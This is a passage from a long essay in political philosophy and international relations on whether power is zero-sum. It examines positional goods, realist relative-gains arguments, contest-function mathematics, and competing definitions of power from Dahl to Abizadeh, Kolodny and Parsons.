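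Hirsch and many later writers describe competition for positional goods as zero-sum. Tyssedal points out that this is strictly true only if supply is absolutely fixed. Builders can often add a few houses to a pleasant suburb without spoiling it, so a family can move in without pushing another out. Drissen objects that even when one person's gain does require another's loss, the two need not be equal in value, so she prefers to call such competitions "win-lose". Her point is compatible with Pagano's definition, which makes the amounts equal and opposite but lets people value them differently, as the lord and the servant did.

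It also matters whether the outcome depends on rank or on the size of the gap, a distinction Drissen borrows from the philosopher Tammy Harel Ben Shahar. In Tyssedal's example, only rank counts, so the fourth-best candidate misses out whether she is slightly or far behind. The recipients were second when the controllers had four times their capacity, and they are still second at forty times. If only rank mattered for power, the controllers' faster growth would not have reduced the recipients' power. It did so only if the size of the gap matters, as it probably does in a fight or an auction for many plots.

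### Whether power is the best example

Pagano treats status and power together, but status is easier to escape. Freiman notes that people can divide into groups that rank themselves by different things, so philosophers tend not to lose self-respect when doctors publish in medical journals. Vlad Tarko, in an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Polycentric Status Contests*, argues that markets tend to break up status hierarchies in much this way. But a servant remains under her master's power even if she takes up a hobby at which she beats him.

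Pagano's account fits command over a person well. If a master decides where his servant sleeps, the servant does not, and giving every master more command would only leave servants with less freedom. But Pagano also claims that the members of a group cannot all be equally powerful without the word losing its meaning. This is doubtful, because people can hold equal powers that are worth having.

Freiman calls voting a stock example of a positional good, and he is right that doubling everyone's votes would give nobody more power. But if three friends share a boat and one of them, the captain, always decides where it goes, they could switch to majority voting between north and south. If each friend is equally likely to favour either direction, whatever the others want, each has a one-in-two chance that the other two will disagree and her vote will decide. These chances add up to one and a half,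 whereas under the captain they added up to one, because she always decided and the others never did.

By this measure the friends have more power in total than before, though the captain has less. Each now has a third of the power, but the fact that these shares add up to one doesn't show that the total is unchanged, because shares add up to one whatever the size of the total.

Vetoes are an even harder case for Pagano. Suppose two sisters inherit a house that neither can sell without the other's signature. Each sister's veto limits the other, so in Pagano's arithmetic each scores +1 for her own veto and −1 for her sister's, for a total of zero. Two lodgers with no say in the sale would also score zero. Yet nobody can sell the house without each sister's consent, a protection the lodgers lack. Neither veto cancels the other, because each prevents only the sales that its holder opposes.

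Pagano and Vatiero defend a similar view about legal rights. They draw on the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who paired each legal advantage with a disadvantage for someone else. If one person has a claim, another has a duty to respect it. If one person has a liberty to do something, the other has no right to prevent it. A power to change someone's legal relations makes that person liable to have them changed, and an immunity means the other person cannot change the holder's legal relations. Pagano and Vatiero infer that "everyone cannot consume claims, liberties, powers and immunities", and count these legal positions as positional goods.

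The inference is sound if it means that no one can have a claim unless someone else has a duty, but not if it means that some people must go without claims. In a village of ten, everybody can have a claim against each of the other nine not to be assaulted, and owe each of them the same duty. Each villager's nine claims and nine duties sum to zero, but most people would gladly give up hitting their neighbours in return for not being hit. Vatiero treats it as an assumption that negative amounts of power bring negative utility, and mentions a masochist who enjoys being deprived of power. A villager who never wanted to hit anyone is a more ordinary exception.

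Some rights take a valuable power away from someone. When a slave gains immunity from being sold, the owner loses the power to sell him. Equal rights may also require officials to enforce them, and a judge has legal powers that other people do not. Pagano and Vatiero are right to warn that legal remedies for positional competition have drawbacks of this kind.

*Positional Goods and Social Equality* (Cass, 2023) helps explain how power can be relative without being scarce. Some goods consist in a position relative to others, such as first place in a race or standing as an equal citizen. Only one runner can finish first, barring a tie, but everyone can be an equal citizen at once. Growth doesn't supply equal standing, since people in a rich country are no more equal as citizens than people in a poor country who have the same standing. Hirsch's pessimism about growth is justified on this point,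 but a society can still provide equal standing to everyone by distributing rights equally.

Wealth is different, because how much it raises its owner's standing depends on what money can buy. Cass suggests that relative poverty would matter less if the rich could buy more consumer goods but not more political influence or far better schools. Cass also recalls Adam Smith's account of rich men who gave up their power for "trinkets and baubles" and became as insignificant as any tradesman in a city. They were still rich but spent their money on things other than ruling people, though nothing in Smith's account required them to keep doing so.

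## The strategic case that security depends on relative strength

The rich men in Adam Smith's account became harmless because they spent their money on luxuries. Realists, the dominant school in the study of international relations, think no state can count on its rivals to do the same. *Why Nations Cooperate* (Stein 1990) traces modern realism to the late 1930s. Realism's founders attacked the West's failure to resist German aggression and ridiculed the hopes others had placed in treaties and the League of Nations.

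Realists start from the fact that no authority stands above states. A state under attack cannot call the police, so it has to protect itself, which realists call self-help. Only resistance stops other states from expanding, so a state that wants to survive has to watch how its strength compares with theirs. Stein observes that realists treat each state as if it were one rational person, whatever its politics at home.

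This is close to Hobbes's argument, and Stein quotes Hobbes's passage about kings standing like gladiators. But Hobbes began from people who are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest. States are not equal in this way. Luxembourg cannot destroy Germany, so a weak state has less protection against a strong one than a weak man has against a strong man.

Gilpin's 1975 statement that power is always relative belongs to this tradition. Read compares him with the mercantilists, early modern writers on economic policy who thought that nations gained both wealth and power at their neighbours' expense. Gilpin agreed with them about power but not about wealth. Suppose two states start with 100 units of wealth each, and trade raises one to 120 and the other to 180. Both are richer, but on Gilpin's view the first has lost power.

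Kenneth Waltz explained in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) why the first state should mind. A state that feels insecure has to ask which side will gain more from a deal, because the side that gains more may use the difference to damage or destroy the other. Waltz thought states mainly want to keep their position. John Mearsheimer went further in a 2001 passage that Read quotes, arguing that each state wants above all to hold as much of the world's power as it can, and that it can add to its share only by taking from others.

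Fiammenghi's *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* contrasts Mearsheimer's "offensive" realism with a "defensive" kind. Defensive realists agree with Robert Art that most states are fairly secure most of the time. They think expansion is often futile, or even makes the expanding state less safe, for example by driving its neighbours into an alliance. Both camps think relative strength matters, but they disagree about how much is enough.

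### Grieco's formula

Joseph Grieco put the realist concern into algebra in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). In his formula, the worth of an agreement to a state is

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own payoff and W is its partner's. The coefficient k stands for the state's sensitivity to gaps in payoffs. If k is 0, the state cares only about what it gets itself. If k is 1, each unit of the partner's lead cancels one unit of the state's own gain. Grieco held that k is always above zero, even between allies. He expected it to be higher between old enemies, and higher when a state can easily turn its payoff into a means of pressure.

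Grieco called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they want above all to stop others from advancing relative to them, because their security rests on their relative capability. So k, his coefficient for how sensitive a state is to gaps in gains, measures something more like fear than envy.

In *Neo-institutional realism*, Lieshout (1992) tests Grieco's formula on a state that expects 25 units from an agreement that gives its partner 60. With k at 0.7, the agreement is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, so the state should accept it. Yet Grieco wrote that a state will turn down or limit cooperation when it expects its partner to gain more, even if its own gain is large. Lieshout concludes that the formula does not capture what Grieco meant. But the formula may be more sensible than Grieco's written claim, since only a very frightened state would give up 25 units because its partner was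 getting 26.

Lieshout's other, more serious objection is that Grieco leaves out what will happen if the state refuses to cooperate. A state may hate that its ally will gain more from an alliance, but it will still join if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy.

Both points apply to the earlier example of the recipients and controllers. The recipients gained 180 units, growing from 20 to 200, while the controllers gained 7,920, growing from 80 to 8,000. The gap is 7,740, so any k above about 0.023 makes U negative. By this formula, even slightly fearful recipients would prefer that nobody had grown. Because the formula counts absolute gains, they might object even if both groups grew at the same rate. If both had grown tenfold, the controllers would have gained 720, and any k above a third would make U negative.

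But the controllers may grow even if the recipients refuse their share. In that case, refusing leaves the recipients with −7,920k, while accepting leaves them with 180 − 7,740k, which is better whatever the value of k. Recipients who fear the gap should still take the money, unless refusing it would slow the controllers.

Grieco's formula quantifies the fear of a rival's lead but does not explain how that lead causes harm. Explaining this requires an account of how strength decides conflicts.

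### The mathematics of contests

A contest function turns the capacities of opposing sides, such as their guns, into each side's chance of winning. According to *Economics of Conflict*, an overview of the field, contest functions play the same role in the theory of conflict as production functions do in the theory of production. A production function shows, for example, how much grain a given amount of land and labour yields.

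Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares two families of these functions. He intends them for wars, but also for lawsuits, election campaigns, strikes and even rivalry between siblings. The older family, which he takes from the economist Gordon Tullock, depends only on the ratio of the two sides' efforts:

p₁ = C₁ᵐ / (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ)

Here C₁ and C₂ are the resources the two sides commit to the contest, and p₁ is the first side's chance of winning, or its share if they can divide the prize. The exponent m measures how strongly an advantage in resources affects p₁. When m is 1, the contest works like a raffle. Recipients who hold 20 of the 100 tickets have a 20% chance. After the unequal growth, they hold 200 of 8,200 tickets, and their chance falls to about 2.4%.

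Hirshleifer's alternative depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(C₂ − C₁)))

where e is about 2.718. This k again says how strongly superior resources tell, and it has nothing to do with Grieco's k. If it is 0.05, the recipients' initial gap of 60 units gives them a chance of about 1 in 21, or roughly 5%. If both groups then grow tenfold, the gap becomes 600 units, and the recipients' chance drops to about one in ten trillion.

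| Recipients and controllers | Ratio form, m = 1 | Ratio form, m = 2 | Difference form, k = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 80 (at the start) | 20% | 5.9% | 4.7% |
| 200 and 800 (both grow tenfold) | 20% | 5.9% | almost 0 |
| 200 and 8,000 (unequal growth) | 2.4% | 0.06% | almost 0 |

So in the difference form, the weaker side can lose nearly all its chance of winning even though it grows just as fast as the stronger side. Whether this could really happen depends on how luck, or noise, works. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, associate the difference form with additive noise, whereas most models of conflict assume multiplicative noise. If a storm always sinks ten ships, luck is additive. The storm can save a fleet that is outnumbered by eight but not one outnumbered by eighty, so luck matters less as fleets grow. If storms instead sink a third of whatever fleet they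 hit, luck is multiplicative. Its effect grows along with the fleets, and only the ratio between them matters.

Hobbes's remarks about numbers fit the ratio form better. He thought that a few extra people could decide a small fight but not a large one. The difference form, however, gives eight people against five the same odds as 5,003 against 5,000. To avoid this result, we would have to lower k as the forces grew. If k fell to a tenth of its value when both groups grew tenfold, the recipients would still have a 4.7% chance of winning. The figure of one in ten trillion therefore shows that equal growth might hurt the weaker side, not that it usually does.

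Hirshleifer wanted a second form because, in the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything, however little its opponent commits. Real losers often keep something, since they may have places to hide, the winner may get tired or distracted, and finding the spoils and carrying them off takes effort. In the difference form, recipients who gave up all resistance at the start would still keep about 1.8% of the prize. Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to suit open battlefields where both sides know what they are facing, and the difference form to suit messier conflicts.

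His other reason comes from military experience. An army gains most when it goes from slightly smaller than the enemy to slightly larger. The difference form fits this because extra strength helps most exactly at equality. In the ratio form, it helps most while a side is still weaker, at about 58% of its opponent's strength when m is 2. Hirshleifer cites T. N. Dupuy's curves for battles between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, which generally put that point close to equality but not exactly there. Dupuy thought the shift reflected the greater effectiveness of German units.

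The two forms also differ on whether peace is possible. In the ratio form, two unarmed parties cannot stay unarmed if each does what is best for itself, because the first to pick up a stick goes from an even chance of winning to certainty. In the difference form, the stick improves its owner's chances only a little and may not be worth the resources it takes. In Hirshleifer's example, with a prize worth 100 and k at 0.04, both sides commit nothing and each takes half.

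One side may also submit. When the prize is worth 400 to one party and 100 to the other, the first commits about 66 units and the second does best by committing nothing, which leaves it about 7% of the prize. A contest without fighting can therefore be very bad for the party that gives up. Ewerhart and Sun extend the analysis to any number of players and find that when luck plays a large or moderate part, at most one player makes any effort.

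Lanchester's square law leaves out luck altogether. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester published it in 1916 for battles in which every soldier can fire at any enemy. Each side then loses soldiers at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting at it. The larger side inflicts losses faster than it suffers them, so its advantage grows throughout the battle. If the two sides' soldiers are equally good and A outnumber B, then by the time all of B are dead, the survivors on the larger side number

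√(A² − B²)

Under Lanchester's square law, a force of 80 loses only about 2.5 in destroying a force of 20. To match the larger force, each of the 20 would have to fight 16 times as well as each enemy, because the law squares the four-to-one ratio. At forty to one, each would have to fight 1,600 times as well.

Hirshleifer points out that the larger force always wins in Lanchester's model, after adjusting for differences in quality, which makes the model the extreme case of the ratio form as m goes to infinity. The model is also extreme in assuming open ground, since in a narrow pass most of the 80 would be stuck at the back, unable to fire.

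### More than two parties

Grieco's formula compares a state with one partner at a time. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), Duncan Snidal argued that concern for relative gains does less to prevent cooperation as the number of states rises.

Suppose a trade deal would give state A 3 units and state B 5. If A and B are the only states, A falls 2 behind, and it will refuse if it cares only about its relative position. If there are ten states, A falls 2 behind B but moves 3 ahead of each of the other eight. B can also offer the deal to one of them if A refuses. A then has a reason to sign even if it cares only about its relative position. Grieco objected to some of Snidal's assumptions, and Snidal replied with a further proof meant to show that his main result did not depend on them.

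The example assumes that A has equal reason to fear all nine other states. If B is next door and the other eight are across an ocean, A may care more about the 2 units it loses to B than about the 24 it gains on the rest. Lieshout cites the economist Kenneth Boulding's law of diminishing strength, "the further, the weaker", which says that a state can use less of its strength the further it operates from home. Extra states also do little for A's security if B is strong enough to defeat all of them together.

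The example of recipients and controllers has only two groups, so Snidal's result does not help the recipients while the controllers act together. The result would help them if the controllers were rivals, because a controller who feared the others might offer the recipients good terms in return for their support, and would not much mind if the recipients gained more from the bargain.

Lieshout also argues that states worry less about gaps in payoffs when their capabilities already differ. The raffle suggests one reason. When the controllers' lead grows from 4:1 to 5:1, the recipients' chance of winning falls from 20% to about 17%. When the lead grows from 40:1 to 50:1, their chance falls only from about 2.4% to about 2%. The recipients have less to fear from the controllers' next gain mainly because their chance of winning is already so small.

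### The cost of using force

Liberals, the realists' main opponents, compare states to traders who get rich by exchange and see conflict as a waste. For years the two sides argued about whether states pursue "absolute" gains, meaning their own, or "relative" gains, meaning their lead over others. Stein argues that both schools start from much the same assumptions, and that these assumptions are compatible with a great deal of both cooperation and conflict.

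*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay by a teacher of international relations, explains Powell's objection to the debate. Economists assume that a firm wants profit whether it is a monopolist or has a hundred competitors, and they explain differences in its behaviour by its circumstances. Scholars of international relations had instead made different assumptions about what states want, and because these were assumptions, no evidence about behaviour could settle which was right.

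In Powell's 1991 model, states care only about their own gains, but a rival that gains more today may later use that advantage to attack. When an attacker would lose little by fighting, a state therefore has reason to refuse a deal that would make it richer but its rival richer still. The state can accept the same deal if fighting would bring losses so large that nobody could profit from an attack.

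Suppose the recipients and controllers disagree about land worth 100, of which the controllers hold 80 and the recipients 20, and that a war would work like the raffle, with the winner taking everything. At the start the controllers have an 80% chance of winning, so they can expect land worth 80 from a war, minus the cost of fighting it. They already have 80, so a war would leave them worse off on average. After the unequal growth their chance is about 97.6%, and they can expect to gain from a war if it costs them less than 17.6. If it would cost them 30, they can expect to end up worse off despite their enormous lead.

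*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* also offers a reply for realists. When two parties divide something that both want, one can get more only if the other gets less, however much each later benefits from peace. The essay's example is the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which confirmed a line that China had largely imposed after the war of 1962. India may have benefited from the goodwill that followed, but it still got less land than it wanted. This seems right about the land, but whether India was less safe afterwards depends on what China could do with its advantage and what it would lose by using it.

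The essay argues that the prospect of repeated dealings doesn't protect a party that the other can eliminate. People often say that two parties who will meet many times have reason to treat each other well because each can punish the other later for cheating, but a party that has been eliminated can't punish anyone. The essay says mafias understand this: "There isn't a second time; there are just dead bodies." A weaker party can rely on repetition only while it is strong enough to survive an attack or could do enough harm to deter one.

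Force can also matter when nobody uses it. If the war over the land would cost the controllers only 5, they can expect to end up with 92.6, so they can credibly demand that much without fighting. The recipients could expect only 2.4 from a war, minus their own costs, so they would probably hand the land over. *Economics of Conflict* makes the general point that parties can use arms to bargain and deter without fighting.

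Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, builds a model around this use of arms. Two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack, and their arms also affect how they resolve disputes. Both would save money by arming less, but neither can safely go below the level that deters the other. The money a state spends on deterrence makes peace worth less to it, so attacking becomes more attractive by comparison. Its rival then needs more arms to deter it, and that spending makes attacking more attractive to the rival too. This loop makes peace expensive even when states know whether their neighbours want their territory. In the usual account of the security dilemma, states arm because they do not know this.

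Relative strength therefore affects security through the stronger party's ability to use or threaten force. If attacking the recipients would never be worth the losses to the controllers, the recipients could fall further behind every year without becoming less safe from attack. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye made a similar argument in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). As Read summarizes their view, military force may be useless for settling disagreements about trade or between allies, but rich states can still help or hurt one another by cooperating or refusing to.

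However, the losses from using force may themselves depend on relative strength. By Lanchester's law, the controllers would lose about 2.5 of their 80 units, or 3% of their force, in defeating the recipients' original 20. After the unequal growth, they would lose about 2.5 of their 8,000 units, or 0.03%, in defeating the recipients' 200, even though the recipients would have ten times as many defenders as before. If war always worked this way, the lead that made victory more likely would also keep the controllers' losses small, and the recipients could not count on the prospect of those losses to protect them for long.

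Some costs don't shrink in this way. A conqueror who burns the orchards he came for loses them, however large his army is. He also loses them if he drives away the only people who know how to tend them, unless he no longer needs anyone to do so.

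## The view that power is an ability everyone can gain

Some theorists start from an ordinary sense of power, the ability to bring things about, and hold that nothing in the idea of an ability stops everyone from having more of it. A conqueror who drives away the people who tended his orchards has shown his power over them, but he still can't make the trees bear fruit. The gardeners' skill is also power in this sense, and they could have taught it to him without losing any of it.

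Read finds the most general form of this idea in the English philosopher John Locke, who observed that fire can melt gold and counted gold's capacity to melt as a power too. Asking whether one thing gains power by taking it from another makes sense only for beings who want things and make choices, and even for them the answer can be no. Hobbes defined power in *Leviathan* as the means to some future good but didn't specify the means, and Read points out that they could be eloquence or a fair exchange as easily as violence. Field finds much the same sense of power as ability in Hobbes's earlier book.

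Writers who separate this power-to from power-over often cite Hanna Pitkin and the political philosopher Peter Morriss. According to *Conversation analysis and power*, which cites both, people usually associate power-over with conflict and domination, and regard power-to as consensual and legitimate because its definition does not mention effects on other people. That inference is mistaken, because people can use an ability to harm others even if its definition does not mention them. For example, someone who knows which mushrooms are deadly has the power to poison dinner guests.

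Gilabert, in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, avoids the mistake by defining power broadly enough to cover both good and bad uses. On his definition, people have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. This includes power over machines, power over oneself, such as the self-discipline to get up at six, and brute force. The philosopher Rainer Forst, by contrast, limits power to influencing other people's reasons, so threatening to shoot someone counts as power but shooting them doesn't. Gilabert replies that such a threat works only because the victim believes the gunman has the power to carry it out. He prefers a broad definition because a narrow one settles by definition what people ought to be able to argue about. The same worry was behind the test that Baldwin borrowed from Oppenheim.

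### How Dahl's definition acquired a loser

The American political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. This defines power-over, but B need not lose anything when A uses it. A piano teacher who gets a child to practise scales has power over the child in Dahl's sense, and so does a friend who talks someone into seeing a doctor.

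Read traces how the idea of a loser was added later, during a debate in the 1960s and 1970s over who really ran American communities. To apply Dahl's definition, researchers had to know what B would otherwise have done, which nobody can observe. Nearly all assumed that B would have followed B's own preferences or interests, so they looked for power where people had acted against theirs. This was easiest to find in open political fights. Nelson Polsby, one of the researchers, thought direct conflict came closest to an experiment on who could affect outcomes.

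Studying conflicts was a sensible enough way to find power. But someone who studied power only in conflicts might conclude that it consists in defeating others, just as someone who studied muscular strength only at wrestling matches might conclude that strength consists in throwing people to the ground.

The researchers' more radical critics kept the assumption and extended it. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that powerful people also win by keeping issues from coming up for a decision. Steven Lukes added in 1974 that the most effective power shapes what people want, so that they never object. He defined exercising power over someone as affecting that person in a way contrary to their interests, which made every case of power-over harmful. In 2005 he replaced this definition with one in which power could affect interests for better or worse, and he called the harmful kind domination.

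Read suggests that a reason for the change is that people who want to overthrow their oppressors need power themselves, including some power over one another. A strike, for example, fails if half the strikers go back to work. If power always harmed those subject to it, a successful revolt could only replace one set of oppressors with another.

Read cites the political scientist Keith Dowding, who argues that groups can be powerless "all on their own". Dowding uses the term "blame fallacy" for the assumption that wherever somebody lacks power, somebody else must be using power to stop them. Farmers who cannot save their crops from locusts, for example, are powerless even though nobody has taken their power.

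Harmless power may still be uncommon. Read concedes that when power is very unequal, the two sides are very unlikely to strengthen each other. But the community researchers assumed from the start that power always has a loser, so they could not have discovered this through their research.

### Whether power-to and power-over are the same thing

The distinction between the two kinds of power may be less sharp than it seems. Pamela Pansardi argued in 2012 that they are two aspects of a single thing, social power, and "refer to the same social facts" (quoted in *Conversation analysis and power*). Both consist of changing someone else's incentives and obtaining an outcome. For example, a customer who can buy a loaf has the power to get bread, and she gets it by giving the baker a reason to hand it over. From the baker's side, the same purchase is an exercise of power over him.

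Even if Pansardi is right, it does not follow that one person's gain in power is another's loss. The argument may seem to support those who think power is relative, since it involves other people in nearly everything a person can do. But the baker has also changed the customer's incentives by putting bread in the window. Each has some power over the other, and both may have more if the town gets richer.

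Morriss agreed that people's dependence on one another matters. He found the point already made in *Man Friday* (1975), a novel by Adrian Mitchell in which Friday goes home and tells his people about England, a cold country where nobody can live indoors without paying. The tribe's doctor asks whether the English are too foolish to build huts. Friday explains that they can't build them because the land belongs to someone else. The English may know how to build a hut, but they depend on landowners to let them do it.

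But Morriss thought this was a fact about how societies work, not about what "power" means, so he continued to treat power as an ability. He also wanted a narrower account of power-over than Pansardi's. A highway robber changes the victim's incentives, but someone who buys a car at a price the dealer was always willing to accept mostly takes up an existing offer, and it seems strained to call this power over the dealer.

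He also defended his older distinction between ability and "ableness", his word for what people can do in their actual circumstances. A good cook with an empty larder has the ability to make supper but not the ableness. Pansardi thought the distinction redundant, but the argument about relative power depends on it, because when a rival grows stronger, a person's abilities stay the same while what she can do with them may change.

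### Abizadeh's analysis

In *The Grammar of Social Power*, Abizadeh (2023) tries to show how ability and conflict each fit into one definition of power. The definition starts with an agent and an outcome. If a woman wants to put on a play in the village hall, she is the agent and the performance is the outcome. Her power is her capacity to make the performance happen, so it is a power-to.

He then adds other people. She needs actors and somebody to build the set, and these are the people whose assistance she can draw on. A neighbour who hates noise may try to stop her. There is also a background of rules and customs, such as who may book the hall. The full definition has four variables within a fixed setting:

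In setting *c*, agent *v* has the capacity to bring about outcome *O*, with the assistance of *X*, despite the resistance of *Y*.

Either group may be empty. If nobody objects to the play, there is no *Y*, but putting it on still takes social power because she needs the actors.

Abizadeh calls what a person can do with other people's help "power-with", and he divides it by how the helpers come to act together. They may share an intention, as a cast of actors does. They may coordinate strategically, each acting on what they expect the others to do, as when people go to a party because they think their friends will be there. Or they may coordinate without strategy, as when walkers who each take the shortest way across a field wear a path into it.

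Power-despite is the capacity to succeed against people who try to prevent the outcome. Abizadeh holds that writers since Max Weber have confused it with power-over, but a person can have either without the other. A prisoner who climbs the wall while the guards hunt for him succeeds despite their resistance, but he does not command them. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, describes the opposite case, a gangster too old to leave his bed or take revenge on anybody, whose men still carry out his wishes because they can't imagine any other life. He has power over his men, but he could not use it to overcome their resistance if they offered any.

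Abizadeh argues against the belief that all social power is power over others. He thinks people hold it because they assume that social power always involves overcoming resistance. His diagnosis also works well against the view that power is zero-sum. If all power were power over others, and having it always meant defeating them, every gain in power would require someone to defeat. But power over others is different from power despite their resistance ("power-despite"), and only the second requires an opponent. People may welcome someone's power over them, as those who follow a mountain guide usually do.

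Even power-despite does not always leave the resister worse off. A father who gets medicine into a struggling toddler overcomes the toddler's resistance, and the toddler is better off for it. But the person who resists still fails to get the outcome they wanted, and to that extent the zero-sum picture is right about power-despite.

Abizadeh holds that power-with and power-over can also support each other. A general has power over a captured town because he has power with his soldiers. Gilabert notes that workers who are weak individually gain a good deal of bargaining power by forming a union.

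Abizadeh's later paper raises another problem for Dahl's definition. Three assassins push a car over a cliff with their victim inside. Any two of them could do it, but one could not. Since all three push, the victim would have died even if any one of them had not. So if exercising power means changing what would otherwise have happened, none of them exercised power. Abizadeh answers that each was a partial cause, because each belongs to two of the three pairs strong enough to push the car over.

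The same problem arises with the three friends who vote on where to take their boat. If power means casting the deciding vote, none of them has any on a day when all three want to go north, even though they go where they want. Counting only decisive acts misses much of the power that people have together, especially when they agree.

### Kolodny's partners and patients

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks resistance should not be in the definition at all. In *Partners and Patients* (2023), he objects that Abizadeh's formula turns all of an agent's power into social power. The difficulty is presumably with the empty groups, since a hermit who picks a blackberry with nobody's help and against nobody's wishes seems to fit the formula, though his power is not very social. Abizadeh could accept part of this conclusion, because he remarks in the later paper that, in a social context, even the power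 to lift boulders depends partly on other people not being disposed to prevent it.

Kolodny proposes instead that social power is the capacity to bring about an outcome with some people's help and thereby affect others. He calls the people affected "patients", and his title calls those who help "partners". If a company dams a river and villagers' wells dry up, the builders are its partners and the villagers are its patients, whether they oppose the dam, welcome it or don't know that it is the cause.

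This matters to anyone worried about security. Suppose the villagers become so poor and scattered that they stop resisting. In Abizadeh's formula, *Y* may then be empty, just as it would be if they had all willingly agreed to the dam. Kolodny's formula still includes them as patients. A definition should include people who have given up, because they are often the most exposed to others' power.

But Kolodny's version covers everyone the dam affects and, unlike Abizadeh's, doesn't consider whether they could have stopped it. Two villages might both be patients of the same company, but only one might have a good lawyer and a vote in the regional assembly. To compare how safe they are, we have to ask what each could do if it resisted. An account of security therefore has to include resistance, even though Kolodny may well be right to leave it out of the definition of social power.

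### Reading and the lawsuit

Suppose ten people in a village of a hundred can read, and a new school teaches the other ninety. The ninety gain the power to read a letter or the instructions on a bottle of medicine, and the original ten can read as well as before. In Abizadeh's terms, the villagers' new ability had no resistance to overcome, because nobody was trying to stop them from reading.

Suppose the two neighbours in court over a strip of land each have a lawyer who costs £1,000 and an even chance of winning. Both then switch to lawyers who cost £10,000. If the case works like the raffle in the simplest contest function, where each pound buys a ticket, their chances are still even, and each has spent an extra £9,000 without becoming more likely to win. If only one of them had switched, her chance would have risen to about 91%.

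The neighbours' goals conflict, while the villagers' goals do not. Only one neighbour can win, so their chances always add up to one, however good their lawyers are. The villagers' chances of reading a letter can all rise together because they have no fixed total.

Gilabert can describe the lawsuit without giving up his definition. He treats power as a matter of degree, and gives the example of two players who are both able to win a game, although one is more likely to win if both try. A defender of power-to can also argue that each neighbour has gained something, since each could now beat most opponents with a £1,000 lawyer, and might do so against a plumber who took the money and never came back. This is true, but each neighbour has gained in ability, to use Morriss's words, without becoming any more able to win this case.

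The reading example also involves a loss of power. Before the school opened, a villager who could not read had to take any letter to one of the ten who could. That person could charge for reading it aloud, or leave out a paragraph. Now that everyone can learn to read, the ten have lost that power over the others.

An ability that everyone ends up with may still change their power relative to one another. If the landlord was among the original ten, the school taught him nothing, while his tenants can now check their leases and write to tenants elsewhere, so they will probably be stronger against him in their next dispute. The benefit went mostly to people who had started behind, the reverse of what happened with the recipients and controllers.

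### What the view concedes

The case against making comparison part of the meaning of "power" succeeds, but it gives us little reason to worry less about security. Suppose a woman wants to keep her house and a man wants to take it. Her power to keep it is a power-despite, so it depends on his resources as well as hers. If he grows stronger, her power may shrink even though she has lost nothing. Security against any hostile party is an ability of this kind, so the theorists who removed conflict from the definition of power still have to include it in their account of security, the ability that worried Hobbes most.

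When two neighbours go to court over a strip of land, only one can win it, but both can keep their houses. Security can therefore depend on other people's strength without being zero-sum.

So power is not relative by definition, but the claim that it is relative wherever people oppose one another still stands. Abizadeh's formula comes close to restating that second claim, since the agent has to succeed despite whatever *Y* can do. But it doesn't specify how much the agent's capacity falls when *Y* gains a given amount. It might fall a lot or hardly at all, and no analysis of the word "power" can settle which.

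People can also move in and out of the two groups. A landowner who needs forty labourers to bring in the harvest has power with them, and they can stop the harvest by staying at home. If he buys a machine that does the work, he no longer needs their help, and their refusal no longer hinders him. They have lost their power over him, although they are as strong and skilled as before.

Even peaceful abilities such as reading can depend indirectly on relative strength. Several slave states in the American South made it a crime to teach slaves to read. Slaves could have learned as well as anyone, and a slaveholder who read a newspaper did not use up anybody else's power to read, so reading was no more zero-sum there than in the village. But other people had the power to stop slaves from learning, or to make reading unsafe for those who had learned.

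Abizadeh thinks a whole society can share some kinds of power equally. His later paper gives the examples of a norm that people nearby must help anyone in danger, and laws that provide basic health care to anyone who needs it. Everyone in such a society has the power to get help without being stronger than anyone else. He counts a benefit as power only if it varies with what the person wants. Water pipes that need no maintenance in people's lifetime benefit them without giving them power, because the pipes would go on delivering water even if everyone came to prefer another drink.

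By this test, the recipients in the earlier example get power from their 200 units, since they can choose what to spend them on. But if their share would be the same size whatever they wanted, they have no power over the share itself and merely benefit from it.

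## The view that a society's total power can grow

Some social theorists have concluded that people create power by organizing themselves, so a society's total power can grow or shrink. For example, no villager can drain a marsh alone, but a village that can raise taxes and assign work may do it in a few summers. The idea seems fairly recent. According to Read, Benedict Anderson believed that it probably did not arise in Europe before the Industrial Revolution.

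The American sociologist Talcott Parsons developed the idea furthest. He also seems to have brought the terms "zero-sum", "power-to" and "power-over" into the study of power.

### Parsons and the bank

Parsons first proposed his theory in 1957, in a reply to the sociologist C. Wright Mills. In *The Power Elite* (1956), Mills had argued that a small, privileged and irresponsible class was gaining more and more of the real power in the United States. Parsons disputed some of Mills's facts and also thought he had the wrong idea of power. Mills treated power only as a way for one group to get what it wants by keeping others from getting what they want.

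Parsons compared power with wealth. An economist who studied how competing families divide bread, but not how it is baked, would miss half the subject. Power, Parsons wrote, also "has to be divided or allocated, but it also has to be produced". He defined it as the capacity to mobilize a society's resources for goals to which the public has committed or may commit itself.

In 1963 he compared governments with banks to explain how a society produces power. Suppose villagers deposit £1,000 in a bank, which lends £800 of it to a miller. The villagers can still write cheques for £1,000, and the miller can spend £800, so together they can spend £1,800. This works as long as the villagers trust the bank and don't all want their money at once. If the miller uses the loan to build a better mill, the village ends up richer too.

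Parsons thought citizens make a similar deposit when they trust a government. He and the political scientist Karl Deutsch contrasted this with political "barter", in which people support rulers in return for particular decisions. A ruler who could only barter would have to win over every landowner before digging each stretch of a drainage canal. A trusted government can commit the whole country to the canal, and people will pay for it and plan around it before they see any benefit. Coercion plays a smaller part. Banks need courts that make borrowers repay, and governments need some way to make people obey, but neither would last long if it had to force everybody.

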